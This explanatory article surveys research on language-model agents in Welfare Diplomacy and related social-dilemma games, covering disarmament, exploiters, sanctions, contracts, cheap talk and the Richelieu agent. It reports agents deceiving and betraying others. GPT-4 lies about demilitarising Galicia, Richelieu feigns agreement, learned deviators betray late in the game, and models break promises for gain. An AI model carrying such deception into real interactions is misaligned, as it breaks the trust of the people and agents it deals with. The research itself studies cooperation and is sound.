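The seven powers start with 22 centres and 22 units, so they would earn nothing if nothing changed. If they shared out the 12 unowned centres and disbanded every unit, they would earn 34 points a year between them. The total therefore depends on how they play, which makes the game general-sum. Their interests still conflict, because each centre has only one owner and an undefended centre is easy to take.

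### A raid on a disarmed neighbour

Suppose two neighbours, A and B, own four centres each. Five years remain, and no other power interferes. If both disband all their units in the first winter, each scores 4 a year and finishes with 20.

Suppose B disarms but A keeps two units, waits two years and then invades. A centre changes hands only if an enemy unit occupies it after the autumn turn, so each unit can capture at most one centre a year. A therefore needs two years to take all four of B's centres, and then disbands its units.

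| Year | A's centres | A's units | A's points | B's centres | B's points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 6 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| 4 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| **Total** | | | **24** | | **10** |

Compared with peace, A gains 4 points and B loses 10, so their combined score falls from 40 to 34. A gave up the missing 6 points to keep two units for three winters. The captured centres still earn points, but for A instead of B.

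If both powers keep two units and neither can break through, each scores 2 a year for four years. In the last winter both can safely disband because no turns remain for an attack, so each scores 4 and finishes with 12. If disarming at once and keeping two units were the only options, they would face a prisoner's dilemma. By keeping its units, A scores 24 instead of 20 when B disarms, and 12 instead of 10 when B does not.

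But B can see A's units and respond. If B builds two units of its own in the second winter and they hold the border until the end, A finishes with 12 and B with 14. A would have done better to disarm, so it has no reason to plan the raid if it expects this response.

But B may not get a warning. A could disarm at first and then build three units in the second winter. All powers choose their builds at the same time, so B would have no units during the following year and no chance to build any until that year ended. If A's units can reach three of B's centres that year and the last one the year after, and B never rebuilds, A finishes with 27 and B with 9. To prevent this, B would need a few units in reserve or help from other powers.

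### Why use this game to measure cooperation?

Mukobi and colleagues wanted a game in which all the players could do better by working together and each had good reason to do so. They wanted success to depend mainly on skills that help the whole group, such as finding and enforcing agreements, and much less on betraying others or forming alliances against them. They also wanted players to prefer different agreements, so that the players would have to bargain and could all lose out if they failed to settle.

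Standard Diplomacy meets these conditions only within smaller alliances. A simpler scoring change could have made the game less hostile. For example, the game could end after a fixed number of turns, with each player scoring the square root of its number of centres. Losing a centre would then lower a player's score slightly more than capturing one would raise it, so players would have less reason to fight.

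The researchers rejected this option because players could simply take the unowned centres and then leave their units in place. Welfare Diplomacy takes more skill at cooperating because players must also agree on when to disarm, and do so without tempting anyone to seize the others' centres.

### When can disarmament last?

An agreement can last without enforcement only if it is an equilibrium, meaning no player can gain by changing its strategy while the others keep theirs. Mukobi and colleagues looked for such agreements on a simplified board. Each player starts with one unit in a single home centre, next to an unowned centre. The unowned centres all border one another.

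In the agreements studied, every player captures the unowned centre next to its home in the first year, then waits until the winter of year *k*, when all players disband their units. If a player breaks the agreement, the others seize enough of its centres to make the betrayal unprofitable.

Before disarming, each player earns 1 point a year, for two centres and one unit. From year *k* onwards, it earns 2. Over a game of *T* years, the total is

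(*k* − 1) + 2(*T* − *k* + 1) = 2*T* − *k* + 1

In a ten-year game, each player scores 20 if they all disarm in the first winter, but only 11 if they wait until the last. With six or more players, every agreement to disarm together in a given winter is provably an equilibrium, except an agreement to disarm two years before the final year.

In a ten-year game, that means disarming in year 8. A player could cheat by keeping its unit and building another while everyone else disbands. It could then seize centres for two years, disband its units in the last winter and finish one point ahead, because the others would have no time to retaliate. If everyone disarmed in year 9 instead, a cheater would have only one year to seize centres, which is too short to gain more than it lost by having extra units.

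Early disarmament earns more but is harder to sustain. If all the players keep their units until the last winter, none of them can take an occupied centre alone. If they disarm sooner, they have to notice when someone rearms, build new units and coordinate a response.

Players may not want to punish someone who breaks an agreement. Units reduce a player's points, so a player might do better by staying out of the punishment. Mukobi and colleagues acknowledge that the agreements are therefore not necessarily subgame-perfect, which would require every player to have a reason to carry out its threats when the time came. A player who realised this might risk cheating.

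In a second version of the board, two players border the same unowned centre and only one can have it, so they might need to bargain. If everyone disarms in the first winter of a ten-year game, the player with the extra centre scores 20 and the other scores 10. Either arrangement is an equilibrium, and both are better than the two players blocking each other every turn. On the real map, Austria, Italy, Russia and Turkey could have a similar dispute over the four unowned centres in the Balkans.

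The researchers expect the full game to have equilibria like these, but they have not proved it. They asked for opinions on several online Diplomacy forums. Respondents liked the variant and expected alliances to be more stable than in the standard game. But they thought it extremely unlikely that all seven players would make an early agreement and keep it, or that disbanding every unit would work. They expected players to build up their forces first, disarm heavily only near the end, and still betray each other late in the game. None had played the variant, so these were predictions based on the standard game.

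### Seven copies of one model

Mukobi and colleagues then built agents from existing language models, with written instructions and no further training. Before each response, a program gave the model the rules, the board, everyone's recent orders, its messages from the current turn and summaries of earlier conversations. The model replied with private reasoning, a list of orders and any messages to send. After three rounds of messages, the program submitted the final orders.

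The instructions explained the choice between armies and points. They said that a power would need some units to enforce agreements and defend itself, but that one with strong peaceful alliances might do well to disband some of its units. This may have encouraged the models to disarm.

The researchers tested how much the wording mattered by removing parts of the instructions and by renaming the points "Oppression Points". They ran most of these tests on Claude Instant 1.2, one of the weaker models, which under every version scored lower than a player choosing at random. In a smaller set of tests on GPT-4 and Claude 2.0, the changes either made no difference or lowered the score. The results do not suggest that better wording would have helped the stronger models, and they do not show how much of the peaceful behaviour came from the instructions.

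The main experiment tested six models from 2023: GPT-4, GPT-3.5, Claude 2.0, Claude Instant 1.2, Llama 2 70B, and GPT-4-base, a version of GPT-4 without the later training that turns a model into an assistant. Each model played five ten-year games, with copies of it controlling all seven powers.

To compare the models, the researchers used a measure called root Nash welfare:

*W* = (*u*₁ × *u*₂ × … × *u*₇)^(1/7)

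where *u*ᵢ is the average number of points that power *i* earned per year. This is the geometric mean of the seven averages, and it rewards equality as well as high totals. If all seven powers average 4 points a year, *W* is 4. If one averages 10 and the other six average 3, the total is the same but *W* falls to about 3.6. If any power earns nothing, *W* is zero.

The highest possible score comes from sharing out all 34 centres in the first year and immediately disbanding every unit. Six powers would then earn 5 points a year and one would earn 4, which gives a *W* of about 4.84. The researchers programmed a set of players to do this as an upper limit, and also used players that chose random orders for comparison.

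GPT-4 scored highest and Claude Instant 1.2 lowest. Mukobi and colleagues chart the scores without giving exact values. They write in their introduction that most of the agents achieve high welfare, but only GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 beat the random players. The random players scored higher than one might expect, probably because their winter orders sometimes disband units, which earns points.

The weaker models could generally follow the rules and give valid orders, so their low scores mostly reflect poor choices. Llama 2, for example, captured no extra centres and seemed to alternate between disbanding many units and rebuilding them. GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 disarmed steadily, but they too captured fewer centres than the programmed players.

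GPT-4 behaved much the same way in all five of its games. Its copies proposed non-aggression pacts in the first spring, took unowned centres and soon began to disband their units. They did not rearm afterwards, and they did not consider attacking anyone in their private reasoning. They also hardly bargained. In one game, Austria told Turkey it planned to move towards Bulgaria, but gave way as soon as Turkey said it wanted the centre too. The rules gave the players something to bargain over, but GPT-4 mostly avoided disputes, so these games reveal little about how well it could settle them.

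The same model was more aggressive in standard Diplomacy. Its copies captured far more centres from each other, planned attacks on third parties and described their own invasions as defensive. In one game, Austria assured Russia that it was turning Galicia into a demilitarised zone by moving its army out. It then ordered that army further into Russian territory and sent another into Galicia. Mukobi and colleagues classify this as a clear lie.

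This comparison supports the claim that the scoring rules affect how much players undermine each other. It does not show that GPT-4 was committed to peace, because the instructions also differed between the two games, and a player wins the standard game by capturing centres.

### Building an exploiter

A group of identical agents can score well even if none of them could cope with an attack. To test for this, the researchers built exploiters, agents designed to profit from how particular other agents play. They first tried instructing language models to exploit the others, but this worked much less well than adding a program that had already learned to fight.

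That program came from earlier research on no-press Diplomacy. It had learned the standard game by reinforcement learning, so it knew how to capture centres but not how to negotiate or earn welfare points. The exploiter combined it with GPT-4 in three stages:

1. **Peace:** The exploiter played as an ordinary GPT-4 agent, under the same instructions as the others.
2. **Attack:** When the other powers had ten or fewer units between them, or after three years if that came sooner, the no-press program took over and began to capture centres.
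3. **Peace again:** When an exploiter held more than ten centres, or when two years remained, GPT-4 took over again, disbanded units and collected points.

The switch to attack came when the other powers were likely to be weakest. The switch back left time to profit from the conquests, because a power with 11 centres earns nothing from them while it keeps 11 units.

In some games, a single exploiter played England, France, Germany, Italy or Turkey. In others, two exploiters played powers that do not border each other, such as France and Russia. The researchers separated the exploiters because they did not expect them to coordinate their attacks.

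They then estimated each model's exploitability, which is how much an opponent can gain by playing against its weaknesses. For a group of exploiters *C*, they calculated

*E* = max over *C* of [min over *i* in *C* of (*u*ᵢ with exploitation − *u*ᵢ without it)]

To score a single exploiter, the researchers took the points per year that a power earned as an exploiter and subtracted its average in the model's ordinary games. They did this for all five powers and kept the largest gain. For two exploiters, they took the smaller gain in each of the five pairs and kept the largest of these. A positive score means that at least one exploiter, or both members of at least one pair, did better by exploiting the others than by playing normally.

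### What the exploiters gained and the others lost

Even a single exploiter gained at the other players' expense. Two exploiters conquered more of the map but divided it between them, so the measured gain was smaller. Mukobi and colleagues again chart each model's results without giving exact values, and they do not list how many points the victims lost.

The measure is limited as a way to compare models. The researchers ran only one game for each choice of exploiters, so the largest of five gains may partly reflect luck. The measure also reflects an exploiter's best opportunity more than what a typical exploiter would earn.

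For the weaker models, part of the gain may not come from exploitation. The exploiter used GPT-4 in its peaceful stages, so in a game with six Llama 2 agents, it could have done better than a seventh Llama 2 agent without attacking anyone. The GPT-4 result avoids this problem because the exploiter differed from the other players only in the attack. That result is therefore the clearest evidence that an agent can cooperate well with its copies and still be easy to exploit.

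The researchers also describe two games in which exploiters did especially well against GPT-4. In one, the exploiter was Germany, which by the spring of 1905 had captured an English home centre and built three new units. England had no units left, but in its private reasoning it still praised Germany for "prioritizing welfare and upholding non-aggression pacts". France, which had a single unit in Marseilles, noticed the German expansion but left its unit where it was and told Germany it was glad their peaceful coexistence was continuing.

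That winter, after Germany had also taken a centre from France, Austria wrote in its reasoning that the aggression was worrying. It then disbanded its only remaining unit to earn another point.

In the other game, France and Russia were the exploiters. In the autumn of 1905, French units stood next to Munich, an empty German home centre. Germany recognised that the moves were aggressive but ordered all its units to hold as a sign of peace, trusting its allies to help if France attacked. France took Munich, and Germany never arranged the help it was counting on. Russia drove an Austrian unit out of Budapest in the same turn. Austria responded by disbanding a fleet and suggesting to Russia that they continue to coexist peacefully.

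A year later, Russia captured the last of Turkey's centres. Turkey had already disbanded all its units, so it could not recover and earned nothing in the last five winters of the ten-year game. In its reasoning that winter, Turkey still described its disarmament strategy as a success.

Exploitation also stops being an advantage if every player tries it. When seven exploiters played each other, they began to disarm as GPT-4 does, then rearmed and fought over the whole board. They scored lower on welfare than seven ordinary GPT-4 agents.

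### Why GPT-4 did not defend itself

In the equilibria on the simplified board, the players disarm but stand ready to rebuild and punish anyone who attacks. GPT-4 only disarmed. Its copies could have built new units each winter as long as they still had an empty home centre, and several had that chance after the first attacks. They could also have agreed to attack the exploiter with their remaining units. But Mukobi and colleagues found that they did not defend against plausible attacks, kept disarming beside aggressive neighbours and failed to organise joint defences.

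GPT-4's copies also relied too much on what other players said. They kept referring to the peace promises everyone had made at the start, even when the exploiters' orders contradicted those promises. Cicero's planner, which modelled other players as acting in their own interest, would probably have treated an armed neighbour beside an empty centre as a threat.

The standard instructions already included the line "Do not romanticize things, be realistic," but this warning did not solve the problem. In the two games the researchers describe, GPT-4 often recognised that another power was behaving aggressively but failed to change its plans in response.

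Forgiveness alone does not explain this. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research on language-model agents, describes an experiment in which GPT-4 played repeated prisoner's dilemmas. After its opponent defected once, GPT-4 refused to cooperate for the rest of the game, even if the opponent started cooperating again. Defection in that game is a single, unmistakable choice, whereas a player in Welfare Diplomacy has to recognise a betrayal from the movements of several units and then work out how to stop it. GPT-4 may have been willing to punish defectors but unable to do so in the more complicated game.

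### Do newer models behave the same way?

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, and few researchers have run Welfare Diplomacy with newer ones. Mohammed, Naszadi and Niculae (2026), in *How Far Can Machine Translation Quality Take You?*, used it to study how translation errors affect cooperation. They ran five games for each setting, with copies of Google's Gemma 4 31B playing all seven powers. Each game lasted four in-game years, with five rounds of messages per turn.

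When all the powers wrote in English, they earned high welfare scores and seldom clashed. They did worse when they could not send messages or exchanged meaningless ones. The agents who wrote in English also disarmed early. In the first winter of one game, Germany announced that it was cutting its forces to two units, though it owned five centres. Austria and Turkey cautiously kept some units, promising each other to stay at three and leave their Balkan border as it was.

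In other games, Germany, France and Austria used a different language from the rest, and a program translated messages between the groups. Welfare stayed fairly stable even with the weaker translators. In 46 messages, a translator turned "disarmament" into its opposite. Games with more of these errors had more clashes between units but almost the same welfare. Perhaps the agents needed only a general sense that the others wanted peace, and the details of any agreement mattered less.

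Mohammed and colleagues did not include exploiters, and nobody seems to have published a test of newer models against the exploiters from 2023. So it is unclear whether Gemma 4 would notice an attack in time, or whether a current model could attack successfully without help from a separate program.

Research on simpler games suggests that newer models are often less willing to cooperate. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found that recent models consistently defected in social dilemmas played only once, so the researchers compared remedies such as contracts and mediators. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) tested nine models on a one-shot prisoner's dilemma. All except GPT-4o, the oldest, defected almost every time.

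One of the defectors was Gemma 4 31B, which disarmed in Welfare Diplomacy. A player in a one-shot game has no later rounds to consider and cannot see what others do before choosing. A model can therefore reasonably defect in that game and cooperate in a longer one, so its behaviour in one is a poor guide to its behaviour in the other.

Repeated games give a more mixed picture. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Cooperation in Next-Generation LLM Agent Systems* (2026) tested four new models in repeated prisoner's dilemmas and found that they kept the cooperative tendency of earlier models in 10 of 12 combinations of model and instructions. Tewolde and colleagues found that the cooperation produced by repetition fell sharply when players faced changing partners. This matters for Welfare Diplomacy because its high scores all come from games between copies of one model.

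Models also differ widely in how much they cooperate. *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker* (2026) describes a game in which agents decide how much to contribute to a group. When copies of one model played together without communicating, Claude cooperated 100% of the time, DeepSeek 64%, Grok 16% and Qwen 0%. GPT-4's readiness to disarm in 2023 therefore doesn't show how language models in general would behave.

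Some agents consider striking first, which GPT-4 never did in the Welfare Diplomacy games that researchers examined. In *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs* (2026), agents repeatedly choose whether to attack or do nothing, and any attack ends the game. In the basic version, where agents do not know when the game will end, some use their private reasoning to argue for attacking as a precaution, while others try to preserve the peace. In versions with public messages, some propose informal rules and appeal to their record of cooperation, and a few openly argue for dominance or a pre-emptive attack. An agent that reasons this way might be harder to surprise than GPT-4 was, but it might also start a war after the others had disarmed to avoid one.

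## Can cooperative agents protect themselves against defectors?

In Welfare Diplomacy, copies of GPT-4 kept disarming while an exploiter took their centres. A year earlier, DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, had studied agents that always react when a partner breaks an agreement. These agents played standard Diplomacy in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy* (Kramár, Eccles and colleagues, 2022). They exchanged structured proposals instead of free text, so software could check exactly what two powers had agreed and whether each had kept to it.

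### Agreements that software can check

The team started with programs that had learned no-press Diplomacy, first by imitating people and then by reinforcement learning. For any position, these programs could suggest plausible orders and estimate each power's chance of winning. The team added two ways to make agreements about the coming turn:

- **Peace agreements:** Two powers agree not to move into provinces the other occupies, not to enter or hold the other's centres, and not to help anyone else do so. The agreement takes effect only if both propose it.
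- **Joint plans:** Each power can propose one plan to each other power, listing an order for every unit the two of them own. Each power then picks one of the plans it has offered or received. Two powers have an agreement only if they pick the same plan.

To decide whether to offer peace, an agent simulates the next turn many times with and without the agreement, and offers it if its own chances improve. A joint plan also has to appeal to the other power, which may have better offers. The agent therefore looks for the plan with the highest value of

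(*d*₁ − *d*₁⁰) × (*d*₂ − *d*₂⁰)

where *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the two powers' chances of winning under the plan, and *d*₁⁰ and *d*₂⁰ are their chances without it. Game theorists call this the Nash bargaining solution. Suppose each power has a 10% chance without a deal. A plan that raises them to 16% and 11% scores 6 × 1 = 6, while one that raises both to 13% scores 3 × 3 = 9. The agent proposes the second plan, although the first has the higher total.

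In the first experiment, the software forced all agents to keep their agreements. Agents that could make joint plans won up to 2.49 times as often as otherwise identical agents that could not negotiate. Agents that could make peace agreements won up to 1.56 times as often.

### What breaking an agreement earned

The researchers then made the agreements non-binding, as in ordinary Diplomacy, and introduced agents that break them, called deviators. A simple deviator negotiates like the others but chooses its orders as if it had agreed to nothing. A conditional deviator assumes its partner will keep the agreement and looks for the best orders on that assumption. If Germany has agreed to move its army from Silesia to Prussia, for example, a conditional deviator playing England can count on that army not returning to defend Berlin.

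Both kinds of deviator did better than agents that always kept their agreements, and the conditional deviators won two to three times as often. Their victims continued to make agreements with them no matter how often they cheated.

### Making betrayal costly

Kramár and colleagues tested two defences. In both, an agent negotiates normally until a partner breaks an agreement with it, then treats that partner differently for the rest of the game. The milder defence is to make no more agreements with the deviator. The stronger one is to fight back. A *sanctioning agent* chooses the orders with the highest value of

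*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning, *V*ⱼ is the deviator's, and α sets how much it cares about hurting the deviator. The researchers set α to 1.

Suppose England has betrayed Germany, and Germany can either guard its border with France or counter-attack England. If it guards the border, Germany and England each have a 20% chance of winning. If it counter-attacks, Germany's chance falls to 17% and England's to 12%. An ordinary agent guards the border, but a sanctioning agent counter-attacks, because that puts its chance of winning 5 percentage points above England's instead of equal to it.

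Refusing further agreements reduced the deviators' advantage and, in some line-ups, eliminated it. Sanctions worked better. When sanctioning agents outnumbered conditional deviators, each deviator won much less often than each sanctioning agent. Sanctions also had no downside among agents that kept their word, because those agents never triggered them.

### A deviator that waits

Conditional deviators are easy to punish because they cheat for even a slight gain, which turns other players against them early. The team therefore built a *learned deviator*, which keeps every agreement until the immediate gain from cheating is large enough and the threat of retaliation is small enough. It treats the threat as small if its partners are weak, or if one partner dominates the remaining players and would probably attack it anyway.

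The researchers placed one learned deviator among six sanctioning agents and ran more than 40,000 games per setting to search for the most profitable thresholds.

| | Peace agreements | Joint plans |
|---|---|---|
| Deviator's advantage in win rate | 1.7% | 1.0% |
| Agreements it kept | 99.8% | 99.7% |
| Average turn on which it first cheated | 82 | 93 |
| Average length of games in which it cheated | 101 turns | 110 turns |
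| Share of those games it won | 53.1% | 52.6% |

The remaining 1.7% advantage is tiny. If every game had exactly one winner, the deviator would win about 14.5% of games and each opponent about 14.2%.

Bachrach and Kramár (2022), in *AI for the board game Diplomacy*, describe sanctions as helping to keep agents honest. The learned deviator was honest only in that it nearly always kept its agreements, which it did because breaking them rarely benefited it. Punishment could not remove the incentive to cheat near the end of the game, when a deviator might win before anyone could respond. Kramár and colleagues point out that human players, too, sometimes keep their promises until one decisive betrayal late in the game.

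### Who pays for the punishment?

In the example above, Germany loses three percentage points to make England lose eight. The other five powers share those 11 points, and France may gain the most, because Germany has left its border with France unguarded. Each of the five would benefit if England were punished, but would prefer Germany to do it.

The sanctioning agents accepted this disadvantage because the researchers had programmed them to. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of such agents is only close to an equilibrium. If the agents could keep learning, some might stop punishing when it hurt their own results, or begin to cheat. The peace agreements in Welfare Diplomacy have the same weakness.

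To punish a deviator on a real board, a power also needs units that can reach it, and its other borders must be quiet or guarded by an ally. In DeepMind's experiments, only agents whose own agreements had been broken retaliated. A deviator that crippled one weak neighbour and kept its word to everyone else could therefore escape serious punishment. To prevent that, other powers would have to help punish the deviator before it attacked them.

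Structured agreements made cheating easy to detect, because an agent only had to compare its partner's orders with a list of permitted ones. An agent that negotiates in English must first work out what the other player promised. GPT-4 often recognised aggression in Welfare Diplomacy and still failed to respond, so detection alone would not be enough to protect an agent.

Experiments in simpler games give further reason to doubt that language models will punish effectively on their own. In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (2025), agents decide how much to contribute to a shared pool and whether to join a group whose members can pay to reward or punish each other. According to *Formal Mechanisms for Market Stability in Self-Interested Agent Societies* (2026), traditional models in that study contributed at rates of 69–94%, while models trained to reason at length before answering contributed at rates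 of 27–63% and argued explicitly for letting others pay.

In a similar game, *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) found that letting agents punish each other slightly reduced contributions. Being punished in one round barely affected how much an agent punished others in the next. In *Evolution of Cooperation in LLM-Agent Societies* (2025), defectors took over when the model set the size of the penalties itself, but agents switched to cooperative strategies when the researchers imposed high penalties.

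Training may help agents protect themselves against defectors. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small model that cooperated with cooperative partners and defected against one that always defected. The study also used simple two-player games, where an agent can punish its partner without exposing itself to anyone else.

### Changing the rules instead

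Another approach is to change the rules so that even selfish agents have a reason to cooperate. Tewolde and colleagues compared several such changes in CoopEval, a set of experiments built around four social dilemmas:

| Game | All cooperate | All defect | One player takes advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 2 each | 1 each | Defector 3, other player 0 |
| Traveller's dilemma | 5 each | 2 each | Player who undercuts 6, other player 2 |
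| Public goods | 1.5 each | 1 each | Defector 2, other two players 1 each |
| Trust game | 10 each | 4 each | Partner 20, investor 0 |

In the traveller's dilemma, two sellers each choose a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the seller with the lower price gets that price plus 2 and the other gets it minus 2, so each wants to undercut the other. In the public goods game, three players each decide whether to put a point into a pool, which grows by half and is then shared equally. In the trust game, an investor decides how much money to give a partner, who quadruples it and decides whether to share the proceeds.

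CoopEval paired six models in every combination and told each to maximise its own points. Without any change to the rules, all the recent models almost always defected. *Corrupted by Reasoning* had linked free-riding to reasoning models, but in CoopEval, Gemini 3 Flash defected whether its reasoning was on or off. Only the older GPT-4o cooperated more often, about half the time in three of the games and about a fifth of the time in the public goods game.

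The researchers then tested four remedies:

- **Repetition:** The same players meet again, with an 80% chance of another round each time, and can see what happened in the last three rounds.
- **Reputation:** Players change partners every round but can see how their new partner behaved in recent rounds. A fuller version also shows how that partner's earlier partners had behaved.
- **Mediation:** Players can let a mediator choose for them, according to a rule they all know in advance.
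- **Contracts:** Players agree on payments that depend on what each of them does, and the software enforces the payments.

The models proposed the mediators and contracts themselves, then voted on which to use. In the prisoner's dilemma, for example, a contract could let a player who cooperates collect 2 points from the other player. If both cooperate, the transfers cancel out and each keeps 2 points. If only one cooperates, the defector gives the cooperator 2 of its 3 points, leaving the defector with 1 and the cooperator with 2. Under this contract, cooperating earns more than defecting, whatever the other player does.

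A mediator could cooperate for both players if both let it decide for them, and defect for the player who uses it if only one does. Players who use the mediator then don't risk cooperating with a defector.

### Which remedies restored cooperation?

Tewolde and colleagues put all four games on one scale, where 0 is what players earn if everyone defects and 1 is what they earn if everyone cooperates. They also simulated what would happen if users gradually switched to whichever models earned the most.

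| Remedy | Average score | Score after users switch models |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.07 | 0.02 |
| Repetition | 0.59 | 0.99 |
| Reputation, partner's record only | 0.32 | not measured |
| Reputation, fuller record | 0.23 | not measured |
| Mediation | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| Contracts | 0.80 | 1.00 |

Contracts and mediation worked best at first, and repetition caught up once the less successful models had lost ground. Reputation helped much less. Under both versions of reputation, models cooperated less with partners who had cooperated in the previous round than with partners who had no record. Giving the models more history made matters worse.

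Tewolde, in *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, suggests that models understand contracts and mediators more easily than records of past behaviour. A contract specifies how the payoffs change, but models have to interpret a record. A past defection might have been greed or a fair punishment, and the models had no way to agree on how to judge it. Tewolde cautions that CoopEval tested only one or two versions of each remedy, so a better-designed reputation system might do well.

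The results also do not show that these remedies would stop a determined exploiter. The simulated switching involved only the study's six models, none built to exploit the others. Tewolde describes tests against exploitative opponents as ongoing work. Even among these models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was sometimes too generous under contracts. In the public goods game it averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point it would have earned if everyone had defected, though its results varied widely between runs.

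### What would the remedies need in Diplomacy?

CoopEval did not include Diplomacy, and its theoretical guarantee does not cover the standard game as a whole. Tewolde and colleagues prove that their remedies can make cooperation an equilibrium if every player prefers it to some equilibrium of the original game. For repetition and reputation, the players must also be likely enough to meet again. Standard Diplomacy does not meet the first condition, because it has no outcome that all seven powers prefer to another. A remedy could still help an alliance, but only at the expense of the powers outside it. Welfare Diplomacy comes closer to meeting the condition, because all seven powers can gain from peace.

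*Contracts* would need someone to enforce them, and Diplomacy players have no points to transfer to each other. The software running a game could reject any order that broke an agreement, as it did in DeepMind's first experiment, but then players could no longer betray agreements they had signed. Without enforcement, a power can sometimes make its promise harder to break. England could reassure Germany by moving its fleet from the Baltic to the Gulf of Bothnia, which borders neither Berlin nor Prussia. The fleet could then no longer attack Berlin, but it also could no longer support the German attack on Prussia.

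With *mediation*, players could let a program choose their orders, but could not change them afterwards. If both England and Germany did so, the program could send the German army into Prussia with the English fleet's support. If only Germany did, the program could order the army back to guard Berlin. This would protect Germany without requiring it to trust England, but it would change the rules of the game.

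Diplomacy is partly a repeated game, because the same powers face each other every turn, but a betrayed power may be too weak to retaliate. Kramár and colleagues suggest having the same opponents play several games. A betrayal that won one game could then hurt the player in the next, provided the others could recognise that player.

*Reputation* would need a public record of promises, because everyone sees the orders but negotiations are private. Austria can see the English fleet enter Berlin without knowing that England had promised to support Germany in Prussia. Germany could complain, but it might make the same complaint if England had promised nothing. Even with a reliable record, agents would have to use it better than the models in CoopEval did.

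### One sentence before each move

Diplomacy's rules already let players talk. Tewolde and colleagues exclude cheap talk from their remedies because defection remains the better choice in a one-off dilemma even when players can talk. Talking might still help in a repeated game, where cooperation can already be an equilibrium and the players need to coordinate on it.

Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026), in *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, tested this with four small open models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. Two copies of a model played one of four games for ten rounds, without knowing when the game would end. The games ranged from the prisoner's dilemma to one in which the players' interests aligned. In half of the 19,200 pairings, each player sent the other a one-sentence message before every round.

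The main measure was how often a player changed its action from one round to the next. On average, messages cut this rate from 63.8% to 18.9%. Of 96 combinations of model, game and story, 71 became significantly more stable. Five became less stable, all in versions that described the game as a social or team situation.

Players also cooperated more in rounds with messages. In the prisoner's dilemma, both players cooperated in 72% of these rounds, compared with 42% of rounds without messages. One player exploited the other in 20%, compared with 33% without messages.

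Part of the improvement came from correcting an odd habit. Without messages, Qwen and Granite usually alternated between their two actions every round, even in games where this lost them points. Gemma and Falcon alternated much less, and messages also changed their behaviour less. In the prisoner's dilemma, messages raised Qwen's cooperation rate from 44% to 91%, but Falcon's only from 70% to 80%.

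The researchers also replaced the messages with irrelevant statements such as "The sky is blue" and measured how likely each model was to switch actions. Real messages reduced switching clearly more than irrelevant text for Qwen. For Falcon, both reduced it about equally, so some of the benefit may not have depended on what the other player said.

Lorè and colleagues did not include a player designed to promise cooperation and then defect. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when doing so serves their interests. Copies of GPT-4 in Welfare Diplomacy kept trusting promises of peace even after exploiters had attacked them. Messages can help willing partners coordinate, but an agent that believes every message is easier to exploit.

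## Can language-model agents teach themselves to play?

The language models in the Welfare Diplomacy and CoopEval experiments did not learn from one game to the next. DORA learned no-press Diplomacy entirely by playing against itself. Since 2024, researchers have tried to make language models improve with practice too, some by giving the model notes from earlier games to read and others by training it on Diplomacy, which changes its parameters.

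*Richelieu* (Guan, Kong and colleagues, 2024) presents an agent that uses notes from past games. It runs on an existing model such as GPT-4 and exchanges messages with other players. The paper calls the agent's practice games "training", but it describes no change to the model's parameters, only a growing memory of past games.

### How Richelieu plays a turn

Before the game, the model receives the map, the rules and some strategic advice. For example, it should consider allying with distant powers against its neighbours, and it should stop any power from becoming too strong. The advice warns that other players may lie and adds that Richelieu may deceive them too. Each turn then has six steps:

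1. **Judge the other powers.** The model reads where every unit is. It then decides what each power is trying to do, which one most needs weakening and which would be the best ally against it.
2. **Set a sub-goal.** Language models tend to chase short-term gains, so the model has to propose an aim that links this turn to winning the game, such as containing a strong rival.
3. **Consult the memory.** The software finds past turns with similar positions and sub-goals. It shows the model what happened next and how well each sub-goal scored, and the model revises its plan.
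4. **Negotiate.** Before writing a message, the model considers whether the other player is lying, what that player really wants and whether it should deceive them. It compares the player's words with the aims it inferred earlier, and takes into account how honest the player has been.
5. **Give orders.** The model chooses orders that fit its sub-goal and what it learned in the negotiation.
6. **Store the turn.** The memory records the position, messages, orders and sub-goal. Later events determine the sub-goal's score, until the agent switches to a substantially different aim.

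To fill the memory, copies of Richelieu play all seven powers against each other. In one example from before these practice games, Richelieu plays France and is winning a war against Austria. It rejects Austria's offer of a truce, and Russia, which has been beating Turkey, wins the game.

In a similar position after self-play, Richelieu identifies Russia as the greater danger. It offers Austria peace and help against England in return for Austria turning on Russia, and the two agree to swap Naples and Munich. France finishes that game with the most centres. This is a single pair of games, but it shows how the memory is supposed to help.

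Richelieu also uses deception. In another game it plays Germany, and England proposes a truce and a joint attack on France. Richelieu suspects that England will move into Belgium once the German units leave, so it pretends to agree, keeps its army in Belgium and tells France that it wants to stop fighting. England attacks Belgium and fails. The attack suggests that England's offer was not sincere either.

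### What each part contributes

Guan and colleagues measured the value of each part by starting with a bare language model and adding the parts one at a time. In each game, three copies of the agent played four copies of Cicero, with messages allowed. The table shows how often each copy of the agent won or was defeated. A copy was defeated if it lost all its centres or another power won.

| Version of the agent | Wins | Defeats |
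|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 0.4% | 94.6% |
| + judging the other powers | 0.7% | 87.5% |
| + sub-goals | 3.3% | 65.3% |
| + negotiation steps | 3.8% | 57.3% |
| + memory | 5.2% | 48.7% |
| + self-play | 6.7% | 44.4% |

Sub-goals brought the largest improvement. The negotiation steps added only half a percentage point to the win rate but reduced defeats by eight points. Self-play raised the win rate from 5.2% to 6.7%, so most of Richelieu's strength came from how the researchers organised the model's reasoning rather than from practice. Each part's contribution might have been different if the researchers had added them in another order.

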